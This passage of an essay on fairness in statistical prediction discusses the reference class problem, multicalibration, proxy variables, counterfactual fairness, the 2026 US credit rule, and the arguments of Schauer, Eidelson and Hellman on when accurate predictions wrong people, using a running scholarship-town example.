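Real cases are harder because finer classes soon contain too few records. Sixty of the 1,000 applicants belong to group B, live in the north and have lower grades. If the college had records of 60 such people from an earlier year and 24 of them had graduated, it would estimate a 40% graduation rate, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Two more yes-or-no questions that each split the class in half would leave 15 people in each smaller class and a margin of about 25 points. Ten such questions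 put to all the applicants would create 1,024 classes for only 1,000 people. Small minorities run out of data first because they start with fewer records.

When the ideal class is too small, an analyst has to combine evidence from broader ones. Franklin repeats an old example about a man who is both a Texan and a philosopher. In the example, 99% of Texans are millionaires but only 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin says the problem of combining these numbers is unsolved.

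Cheng proposes a practical way around this problem. A very narrow class resembles an overfitted curve, which follows the random noise in its data and so predicts new cases badly. Statisticians have criteria that balance a model's fit against its complexity, and a court could use them to compare the classes each side proposes. Cheng claims only that these criteria can show which of two classes is better, not that they can find the best possible one. Such a comparison might also help a rejected borrower challenge a lender's choice of class.

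However, these criteria depend only on accuracy. In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, race still helped to predict missed court dates after they accounted for the other inputs. Race was therefore relevant by Franklin's definition, and a court looking for the narrowest usable class would have to judge defendants partly by race. Judges would then have released fewer Black defendants, with almost no reduction in missed court dates. Someone who objects to that trade-off needs a non-statistical reason.

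### Calibration across many groups

Computer scientists have found a way to avoid choosing a single class. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, ask for scores that are calibrated in a very large collection of overlapping groups at once. For every group S in the collection and every score v, the scores must satisfy

|Pr(Y = 1 | person in S, score = v) − v| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

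The procedure starts with any set of scores and looks for a group whose members with a certain score have an outcome rate that differs from that score by more than α. It changes those people's scores to match their outcome rate, then repeats the search. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores by the share of the population affected times the square of the gap. That error is always between 0 and 1, so the procedure must stop after at most 1/(mα²) corrections, where m is the smallest share it considers.

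Suppose the college in the scholarship town starts by scoring everyone at 55% and checks six groups: A, B, north, south, high grades and lower grades. Applicants with high grades graduate 15 percentage points more often than predicted, so the college raises their score to 70% and lowers the others' to 40%. The average squared error drops from 0.2475 to 0.225. The scores are now calibrated in all six groups, without the college having to decide which group was the right one.

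The number of records the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so checking a million groups takes far less than a thousand times as much data as checking a thousand. But the method also needs more records as the smallest group becomes rarer, so its guarantees are weak for people whose group barely appears in the data.

A related result considerably weakens the reference class problem for institutions that make many predictions. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a way to reconcile two models that often disagree. The analyst takes the people to whom one model gives clearly higher scores than the other. At least one model's average score for this group must be wrong, and the analyst uses the true outcomes to find out which. The analyst then corrects that model and repeats the comparison until the two agree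 about nearly everyone. For example, a model that uses only addresses gives every applicant with lower grades a higher score than a model that uses grades. Only 40% of these applicants graduate, so the address model is wrong about them. A lender with plenty of data therefore need not choose between two equally good models that rank its customers very differently, although the method guarantees nothing about any individual customer.

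Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, apply the same idea to decisions. Suppose that groups A and B each contain equal numbers of men and women, and a college gives scholarships to all the men in group A and all the women in group B. Half of each group and half of each sex receive one, so separate checks by group and by sex find nothing wrong, yet no woman in group A gets a scholarship. Kearns and colleagues therefore require nearly equal selection rates, or nearly equal rates of one type of error, across a huge number of combined subgroups. For selection rates, the condition is

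(subgroup's share of the population) × |its selection rate − the overall rate| ≤ γ.

The first factor weakens the protection of small subgroups. If γ is 0.01, the rate for a subgroup that makes up 20% of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points, but the rate for one that makes up 2% can differ by up to 50. Without an allowance like this, chance differences in tiny subgroups would make the condition impossible to check.

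### Whether a score can mean the same for everyone

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing regardless of a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it cannot do this for individuals. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that had the predicted outcome.

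| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a risk of 80% when classified by race or age, 67.5% by sex and 70% by all three. A judge who hears that the tool is calibrated by race still does not know what risk Emily's score of 8 represents.

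Multicalibration would correct Emily's score to 70%. Hu replies that the problem would remain, because another fact about her, such as a disability, could change the figure again. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, since the people an imperfect one gets wrong form a group themselves. Hu also argues that a judge must know the tool was calibrated in the right groups to trust that its scores mean the same for everyone. But a judge who could find each person's right group could look up the risk directly and would not need that assurance.

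Hu also considers the more modest defence that calibration only ensures that scores mean the same thing across groups on average. Hu accepts this but calls it "cold comfort" to the person the judge is scoring. Emily gains little from learning that white people's scores are right on average if hers is too high.

The argument is convincing against the strong claim about individuals, but calibration still has a use. Nobody can identify in advance everyone a tool will be wrong about, and it seems harsh to call a lender unfair for failing to correct errors it had no means of finding. But a lender can look for errors that correlate with sex or race. Hu allows that calibration may still be valuable as a diagnostic, and the Florida figures for men and women are a good example of that use.

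### Predicting the wrong outcome

All these methods compare scores with a recorded outcome, but none tests whether that outcome was the right one to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The tool predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and did not use race as an input. At one large hospital, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

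The scores predicted costs about equally well for both races. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and at the threshold for automatic entry they had 26% more chronic conditions. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. As a result, 17.7% of the patients who qualified automatically were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had had the same chance of qualifying.

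They then trained new models on the same inputs to predict different outcomes. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. Dividing patients more finely could not have made up for predicting the wrong outcome, because a perfect prediction of cost would still have ranked patients by what hospitals would spend on them.

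The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool was not discriminatory.

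Supporters of better variables can fairly count this as a success, since a better variable removed most of the disparity. But people first had to decide that the programme existed to help the sick rather than contain costs. The scholarship college faces a similar choice. If it wants its money to make the most difference, it should predict how much a scholarship would raise each applicant's chance of graduating. Applicants with lower grades might then rank above those with higher grades.

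Better information can also reduce the number of graduates lost by dividing scholarships equally. If the college knew exactly who would graduate, it could give 250 scholarships to each group, choosing from 290 future graduates in group A and 260 in group B, and every recipient would graduate. With the information it has, the most accurate scores are based on grades. These scores are calibrated in every group the college can define, but if the college uses them to award scholarships, 300 still go to group A and 200 to group B.

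In another of DeDeo's transplant examples, more detailed health records show that diet, smoking or exercise habits common in one ethnic group lower its members' chances of survival. A hospital that wants to save as many years of life as possible would then give that group fewer organs. If the difference in survival is real, dividing the patients more finely will not remove it, and the hospital still has to decide whether to let that difference determine who gets a transplant.

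## Deciding which variables are acceptable

However much data an institution deletes or adds, it still has to choose which variables to use. Most people would let a lender consider past repayments but not race. ZIP codes, colleges attended and shopping habits are harder to classify, and people usually object to them because they are proxies. If there were a purely factual test for proxies, an analyst could list the acceptable variables without first taking a moral position, and DeDeo would be wrong to put the ethical commitment first.

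Johnson separates the practical problem of keeping substitutes out of a model from the "hard proxy problem", the conceptual question of what makes a variable a proxy. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Hellman (2025) sorts existing answers into three types, based on statistics, history or intention.

### Three accounts of what makes a proxy

Prince and Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as a variable that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. To test this, an analyst compares people who share the trait and checks whether the variable still predicts the outcome. In the scholarship town, northerners graduate 3.6 percentage points more often than southerners, but the difference disappears within each group, so address is a proxy for group membership. Grades are not a proxy, because applicants with high grades graduate 30 percentage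 points more often than the rest in both groups.

The word "only" makes this test very strict. Suppose the graduation rate within each group were one percentage point higher for northerners than for southerners, and the groups' overall rates stayed the same. The gap between north and south would be about 4.2 points, and roughly three-quarters of it would still come from group membership. But address would no longer count as a proxy, because it would have some predictive power of its own.

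On Johnson's historical account, a variable is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against their group. The variable need not correlate with the group today. Address would be a proxy in the scholarship town if landlords had once refused to rent to group B north of the tracks, but not if the two groups had simply settled near different factories. Grades might also be a proxy if discrimination had left group B with worse schools.

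The intentional account comes from American constitutional law. Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. On this account, a college uses addresses as a proxy only if it uses them to keep out group B, so using them to save money does not count.

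### Hellman's test cases

Hellman tests the accounts on several examples. In one, from Prince and Schwarcz, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, and its model instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In another, a bank's model has no data on race but uses ZIP codes to predict repayment and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman calls this "unintentional redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. In a third, a college that may not consider race prefers applicants whose parents did not go to college, because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students.

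| Case | Statistical account | Historical account | Intentional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook support group | Proxy | Probably not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| ZIP codes and loans | Not a proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| First-generation students | Depends on the college's goal | Plausibly a proxy | Proxy, if intention is enough |

The Facebook group helps the insurer only because its members tend to carry the gene. But people with a genetic disease would probably seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so the historical account doesn't cover this case. ZIP codes predict repayment partly because they reflect wealth and income, so they would be useful even among borrowers of the same race. The historical account does cover them, because past discrimination helps to explain who lives where.

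Whether a preference for first-generation students is statistically justified depends on what the college is trying to achieve. If it wants students who have done well without college-educated parents, the preference is useful whatever an applicant's race, but if it wants only a racially diverse class, the preference is useful only because first-generation status correlates with race.

The verdict based on intention is also uncertain, because *Feeney* made intention necessary for discrimination by proxy but American courts have not settled whether it is sufficient. In guidance issued in July 2025, the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, took the position that it is. She warned universities and other recipients of federal money that neutral criteria which function as proxies are unlawful if someone designs or applies them to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

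None of the accounts gives the expected answer in every case, so a list-maker needs a way to choose between them. Hellman thinks that readers who call the Facebook group a proxy are judging that the insurer should face the same rules as if it had used a genetic test, rather than reporting a fact about the word. She finds the same kind of judgement in Johnson's method, which assumes that a case that feels "morally dubious" probably involves a significant connection to the protected group. If Hellman is right, the examples meant to identify the correct factual test already depend on moral opinions.

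### What discrimination is and why some traits have protection

Hellman accepts all three accounts as descriptions of how people use the word "proxy". But people arguing about discrimination want to decide when an institution that uses one variable should be treated as if it had used the protected trait itself. An institution treated this way needs the same strong justification that it would need for using race or sex openly, so its use of the variable is not always wrong.

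What counts as a proxy depends on the purpose of using one. A club member who cannot attend a meeting may choose a colleague to vote as her proxy. If the club's president chose the colleague instead, the club might still call that person a proxy, but the vote would no longer express the absent member's wishes. Hellman argues that the definition of a proxy in discrimination cases similarly depends on what discrimination is and why law and morality protect some traits and not others.

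Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously rates a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified than a white applicant, Jane. Jack has discriminated if it is enough for race to cause his decision, but not if discrimination requires him to take race as a reason. The reason-based view allows only the intentional account of proxies, under which a trained model would almost never count as using a proxy unless someone had instructed it to. The causal view allows all three accounts, so people still have to choose among them.

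Hellman makes that choice by asking why traits such as race and sex have special protection. Her own answer is that using them is more likely to demean people than using, say, the first letter of their surname. She therefore counts a variable as a proxy if excluding people by it sends a message similar to that of excluding them by a protected trait. She concludes that rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is like rejecting women. ZIP codes are a less clear case, but they are plausibly a proxy for race because the public associates them with redlining. The preference for first-generation students is not a proxy, because it does not demean anyone as a racial preference might.

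She does not defend these views in the paper, and people who start from other views would list different variables as acceptable. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to choose people with their race in mind would condemn the first-generation preference regardless of the message it sends. Her account may also suit single, familiar variables better than large datasets. A combination of 100 weak clues can reveal a person's race without having any public meaning, so her definition might not cover a lender that relied on such a combination.

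Hellman's argument shows that listing the acceptable variables requires a moral judgement, but it does not establish DeDeo's fifth premise. A legislature could decide on moral grounds to ban ZIP codes and then accept whatever predictions lenders made from the remaining data. The ban would be an ethical constraint on the inputs, but it would not require any particular outcome.

### Asking for a causal mechanism

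DeDeo considers a stricter rule that treats every variable as "guilty until proven innocent". A decision-maker could use a variable only after identifying the mechanism that connects it to the outcome and showing that the mechanism is ethically neutral.

Suppose physically fit applicants are more likely to graduate, and a scholarship committee wants to use fitness as a sign of character. The committee might reason that persistent students like difficult tasks, so some of them train for a competitive sport and become fit. DeDeo suggests checking this explanation against other evidence. If excellence at handball indicates persistence as reliably as excellence at squash, the committee has no reason to favour a Manhattan squash player over a Bronx handball player. A model that scores squash players higher may be detecting membership of a social circle with good contacts in banking.

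A story about persistence may be true but incomplete, because persistent children cannot train without playgrounds and coaches, and wealthier children have more access to both. DeDeo says a committee that accepted this second pathway, from wealth to fitness, might stop using fitness or compare applicants only with others from similar economic backgrounds.

He distinguishes two questions that people want answered: which facts about a person led to a decision, and how the person came to have those characteristics. Some techniques can help with the first question by tracing which inputs affected a model's prediction or reducing a complicated model to a few readable rules. They do not answer the second, such as why one applicant plays squash and another does not.

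Requiring a mechanism would catch many variables that a correlation test would miss, but lenders would have to give up variables that predict well for unknown reasons. And if any link to past disadvantage were enough to rule out a variable, few would remain. All 11 inputs in Yang and Dobbie's study of pretrial release correlated with race, and a critic could tell a troubling causal story about most of them. The committee therefore needs a standard for which mechanisms are neutral, and it cannot derive one from the causal facts.

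### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have tried to make causal reasoning exact enough for a model to use. They draw diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Suppose that group B's schools in the scholarship town have less money, which lowers their pupils' marks. Persistence raises marks and is equally common in both groups. A family's group also affects where it can find a home. The college could draw these assumptions as follows:

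- group → school funding → marks → award
- persistence → marks
- group → address → award

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a criterion for such diagrams in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally, for a person with features x in group a,

Pr(Ŷ_a = y | x, a) = Pr(Ŷ_a′ = y | x, a),

where Ŷ_a is the decision the person would receive as a member of group a, and Ŷ_a′ is the decision the same person would receive as a member of group a′. The comparison changes everything that group membership affects, such as schooling, and keeps everything else the same.

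Suppose better-funded schools add ten marks, the college awards scholarships to applicants who score at least 70, and a student from group B scores 65. The college first works out what her score implies about her persistence. It then calculates that she would have scored 75 in group A, with the same persistence but a better-funded school. That score would have won her a scholarship, so rejecting her is unfair by this criterion. The college could correct this by adding ten marks to every score from group B, or by measuring persistence directly. It would also have to stop using addresses, or correct for the effect of group membership on them.

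Kusner and colleagues give an example in which an insurer charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even if it has no data on race. It needs to know drivers' race to separate the two reasons for choosing red. This supports DeDeo's view that a decision-maker sometimes has to know a protected characteristic to treat people fairly.

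In a simple diagram like this one, counterfactual fairness determines the result for groups as well as the treatment of individuals, so examining causes does not avoid a constraint on outcomes. The college must accept the same share of group B as it would if all of group B's members had belonged to group A. With group A's schools and homes, and the same mix of persistence, those applicants would be statistically indistinguishable from the real members of group A. The college must therefore accept equal shares of the two groups, which means 250 scholarships each.

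### Resolving variables

Many people would say that a college may reasonably consider marks even if group membership affects them. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues allow for this in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). They define a resolving variable as one that the protected trait influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. They call a decision discriminatory if any causal path leads from the trait to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

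The 1973 admissions figures from Berkeley show how much the label matters. The diagram has two paths:

- sex → choice of department → admission
- sex → admission

If choice of department is a resolving variable, only the direct path from sex to admission is objectionable. The relevant evidence is then the admission figures for each department, where women did about as well as men or better. If it is not a resolving variable, perhaps because schools steered girls away from well-funded subjects, the path through departments is objectionable too, and the overall difference between men and women also counts against the university. People can disagree about whether department choice is a resolving variable even if they agree on the admission figures and the causal graph.

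The same is true of the scholarship town. If the college treats marks as a resolving variable and stops using addresses, it can still select applicants by marks, and group A will receive more scholarships. If it treats neither variable as resolving, it must give the two groups equal shares.

Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more lenient approach, in which a causal path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that people have labelled a proxy. DeDeo's presumption of guilt matches the stricter approach. If nobody has yet judged a variable, an institution may use it under the lenient approach but not under the stricter one. Choosing between the two approaches is therefore also a moral decision.

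A causal diagram therefore cannot show which path is fair, but it can make a moral disagreement more precise by showing, for example, that deleting group membership leaves the path through schools in place. It can also expose a bad excuse, such as a committee's claim to reward persistence when its model rewards access to squash courts. DeDeo hoped that citizens could use readable causal models as a "moral schematic" for debating an algorithm. The diagram must also be correct to be useful in this way, but several diagrams can often fit the same records, and nobody can observe what mark the student from group B would have received in group A.

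### Whether race and sex are separate causes

Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagrams themselves. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), they point out that causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that someone could change one causal relationship without changing the others. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department means treating sex as a trait that a person has independently, which then affects what she studies. This implies that sex would still be the same thing if all its arrows were different.

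Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake about what social groups are. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex, such as expectations of women and ideas about which work suits them, are part of what makes sex a social category. Without them, only bodily differences would remain, and these would have no more social importance than blood types. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of what sex means in a particular society, so a diagram that separates sex from that meaning leaves out what it was meant to represent.

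Their objection creates a dilemma for counterfactual fairness. If a college imagines an applicant with a different race but the same schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by other people, it has changed little more than skin colour. If it changes those things too, it is unclear why the imagined person is still the same applicant. Hu takes a similar view of race in algorithms. According to Hellman, Hu holds that some of the correlations a model finds "disclose social facts that define the category 'Black'". In a segregated town, living south of the tracks might then be part of what it means to belong to group B, rather than an effect of belonging to it.

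Some defenders of causal methods reply that researchers need to change only how other people perceive a person's race, not the race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers almost 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. The experiment shows that the names affected employers' decisions, regardless of what race is. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can reveal discrimination, but she denies that they isolate race as a cause, because researchers can choose suitable names only if they already know what people associate with being Black.

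The reply works best when someone reacts to an applicant's apparent race. It is less helpful for a credit model, which instead uses incomes and addresses that may reflect decades of unequal treatment. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) suggests dividing race into components such as neighbourhood, dialect and skin colour, so that researchers can study the effects of each without treating race as a single cause. This makes many causal questions answerable, but someone still has to decide which components a lender may consider.

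Hellman thinks the dispute often makes no practical difference. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, the employer should face the same demand for justification whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it. But she acknowledges that this will not resolve every case. Some features that Hu would count as part of race might not meet a given definition of a proxy.

### The 2026 credit rule in the United States

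These disagreements became more important for American lenders in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The earlier regulation included an "effects test" for indirect discrimination. A lender could defend a neutral practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method could reasonably meet as well. A lender that used ZIP codes might therefore have had to justify them whether or not they were a proxy for race.

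The new rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes the effects test but still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. The wording closely follows Bondi's guidance to universities. Under this rule, a variable can be a proxy by the statistical or historical account and still be lawful under the Act, as long as nobody chose or used it for a discriminatory purpose.

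A bank whose model happens to rely on ZIP codes would therefore probably not violate the new rule. The CFPB's official commentary adds that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". Critics told the agency that intentional discrimination would be especially hard to prove when lenders use automated models. The CFPB answered that neutral policies would still be unlawful if they were proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It also argued that liability for effects could burden AI developers and hinder models that might expand access to credit.

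The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Act. Congress banned discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, but did not include a phrase about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", which appears in employment law. Supporters of the effects test pointed to a statement in a Senate report from the time of the 1976 amendments that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The agency gave this less weight than the text. It also worried that lenders would take race into account to avoid unequal results, which it thought might conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

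The definition covers intentions to help as well as to harm. A lender that preferred first-generation homebuyers to lend to more Black families could be using an unlawful proxy, even though Hellman would not call it one. The law is less clear about a lender that tests its model for racial disparities and replaces a variable to reduce them. This lender selects a neutral variable partly because of its effect on a racial group, and a regulator might conclude that it intends to advantage that group. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, and others asked whether statistical disparities alone could prove intentional discrimination. The agency declined to settle either question in the rule.

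Opponents have challenged the rule in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two companies sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May, arguing that the Act itself permits claims based on effects. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, and it took effect on 21 July. Both sides have asked for a decision without a trial, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer reported that two other organisations, whose October suit is before a federal court in Massachusetts, also object to new limits on programmes that direct credit to disadvantaged groups.

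Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal anti-discrimination law (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association says the state is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

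## When an accurate prediction wrongs a person

Disputes about proxies and causal paths end in moral judgements about which predictions an institution may act on. Anyone who wants to restrict accurate predictions has to defend those judgements, because ignoring true information is wasteful and may be unfair to other people. We can compare the defences using four cases in which we assume the statistics are correct.

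- An insurer charges young drivers more because they have more accidents.
- An insurer charges women less than men for car insurance because their claims cost less on average.
- A bank refuses a woman a loan because people in her neighbourhood often default.
- A clinic offers pregnancy tests only to women.

### Schauer's defence of generalisations

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the case for using such predictions in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), though he does not defend false stereotypes. He calls a generalisation sound if members of a group show a trait more often than other people do, even if most members never show it. *Profiling, Good and Bad*, a Harvard Magazine article about the book, reports that pit bulls made up 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely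 as another dog to kill someone. Nearly all pit bulls killed nobody, so a ban would be hard on many harmless dogs and their owners, but a town deciding which dogs to regulate would be foolish to ignore the breed.

Schauer starts from the premise that nobody can avoid generalising. A driving examiner watches someone for half an hour and draws a conclusion about decades of driving. A court trusts an eyewitness because people who see a face in good light usually recognise it later. Even a bank that looks only at an applicant's own repayments assumes that people who repaid in the past tend to repay again. Laws generalise too, since a voting age of 18 excludes some well-informed 17-year-olds. In a review of Schauer's book, also titled *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Stein recalls that two legal scholars in 1949 called it a paradox that the US Constitution promises equal laws while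 laws constantly sort people into classes.

His other premise is that ignoring sound evidence leaves someone else worse off. Suppose young drivers make up a tenth of an insurer's customers and cost it $1,500 a year each, while older drivers cost $700. If the insurer ignores age, it must charge everyone $780 to cover its costs. Young drivers then save $720 each, and older drivers each pay $80 more. It follows that a critic can't object to a generalisation merely because it is one, but must explain what is wrong with using it in this particular case.

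Schauer accepts that some limits are justified. He thinks equality sometimes requires institutions to treat people alike despite real differences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with airport security, where every passenger's bag goes through the scanner although some passengers are much more likely than others to carry a weapon. Schauer also defends bans on sex discrimination. He argues that people tend to exaggerate generalisations about sex and rely on them too often, so the law makes people rely on them less than the evidence alone would justify.

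That reason has little force against an insurer that has precisely measured the difference between men and women. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on computational profiling, agrees with Schauer that statistical profiling is a universal part of human thought and not wrong in itself, but holds that a statistically sound profile can still be objectionable. The remaining question is what could make such a profile objectionable when nobody has exaggerated the difference.

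### Treating people as individuals

The Los Angeles water and power department made its female employees pay about 15% more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that this generalisation was true but ruled the practice unlawful. Many women die younger than the average man, and the Court held that civil rights law protects individuals, not classes.

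The simplest argument for this view is that people are entitled to be judged on facts about themselves, and that a group statistic is a fact about other people. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) rejected the second premise in *We Are All Different*, arguing that all evidence about a person is ultimately statistical. Two missed payments count against a borrower only because other people who missed payments later defaulted. He suggested that treating someone as an individual means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include the person's sex or age. On this definition, an insurer that ignored a driver's age would treat the driver less as an individual.

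In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that the requirement is to respect people's autonomy. He agrees that it cannot be a ban on generalising. He starts from the premise that people shape their own lives through their choices, and that respecting them involves taking this seriously. A decision-maker can fail to do so by ignoring relevant and reasonably available evidence of how someone has used her autonomy, or by treating her future choices as if her group membership had already determined them.

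An insurer might price a 19-year-old's policy on age alone even though two years of speed and braking data from a device in her car show that she drives carefully. The insurer would then disregard how she chose to drive. If she had instead passed her test yesterday, the insurer would have only her age to use and would not wrong her by using it.

An objector may ask why people's choices deserve special weight, since a driving record is also statistical evidence and an insurer cares only about how well it predicts. Eidelson can accept that the record is statistical, because his distinction concerns what the evidence is about. People have a stronger complaint when a judgement ignores what they have done than when it ignores, say, their height.

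However, his account restricts accurate predictions very little. An institution must consider evidence of a person's choices only where it is relevant, and relevant evidence normally makes a prediction more accurate. The argument therefore supports collecting more data about people, as advocates of better variables recommend. It also allows inferences from protected characteristics. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them, for instance when someone's achievements mean more given the obstacles she faced.

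### Compounding past injustice

Hellman has also developed an argument about the history behind a prediction. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) describes a 1969 case in which she found an early version of it. A paper company promoted workers by seniority, which effectively kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs, and a federal appeals court forbade the system.

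The main example in Hellman (2020), *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and those who leave their abuser are at especially high risk of being killed. A life insurer that prices accurately will therefore charge Amy more. The data contain no error, so better data would not help her.

1. Amy's higher risk is the result of an injustice.
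2. The insurer takes that injustice, or its immediate effects, as its reason for charging her more.
3. The higher premium adds to the harm that the injustice has done her.
4. Someone who adds to the harm of an injustice in this way bears some responsibility for the addition.
5. The insurer therefore has a moral reason not to charge her more.

The second premise distinguishes the insurer from someone who merely makes a victim's situation worse. If an entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery, the new shop adds to the harm of the robbery. On Hellman's view, the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if they opened the shop because of the robbery or the trouble it caused.

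Hellman applies the argument widely, with examples from hiring and lending. In one example, Aliyah attended a school that received less than its fair share of public money, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The employer does not care about her schooling, but it chose its criteria knowing that some applicants lack skills because of injustice. In another, Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him, so a bank considers using credit history, health and marital status instead of income to assess him, but discrimination may have damaged all of these too.

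An obvious worry is that the argument forbids too much. Injustice affects what people know, earn and own, so employers could hardly prefer skilled workers and lenders could hardly consider income. Hellman answers that the argument establishes only a moral reason against such decisions, which other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner became abusive after suffering abuse. She concedes that the principle may help applicants only when they are slightly less qualified than a competitor.

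This reply makes the principle plausible but weaker than an ethical constraint, because a lender could give the reason its due weight and still refuse Darnell. Hellman does defend firmer rules in some areas. Suppose 2% of a life insurer's customers are abuse victims with expected claims of $1,000 a year, and everyone else's expected claims are $500. Charging everyone $510 would cover the cost. But if a competitor offered the others $500, they could leave, and the first insurer would lose $490 on each of the abuse victims it still insured. Hellman therefore thinks a law may be necessary, and reports that 42 states have banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* also defends a stricter rule for governments, under which courts should ask why sex predicts the trait in question and presume that its use is forbidden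 if the likely reason is past injustice.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, objects to the second premise. He imagines a state that decides on early release from prison by testing for a violent personality. One prisoner fails the test because child abuse made him more violent. The state would have used the same test in a world without child abuse, and it is indifferent to how anyone became violent. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes others who are as badly off, as responsible for their situation and as dangerous. He accepts that using a history of abuse itself as a criterion may be wrong, because this exploits the injustice. Hellman replied that basing a decision on the effects of injustice is wrong too, and that their intuitions may differ.

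Eidelson's distinction separates address from grades in the scholarship town. Address predicts graduation only because the groups live apart and graduate at different rates, so a college that selects by address exploits injustice if injustice caused that pattern. Selecting by grades doesn't exploit injustice, even if group B had worse schools, because grades would predict graduation in a perfectly just town too. Hellman's broader principle counts against using either variable. This disagreement matters a good deal because many of the variables in predictive models, like grades, would still be predictive in a just society. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that some versions of the duty only rarely conflict with decisions that use algorithms.

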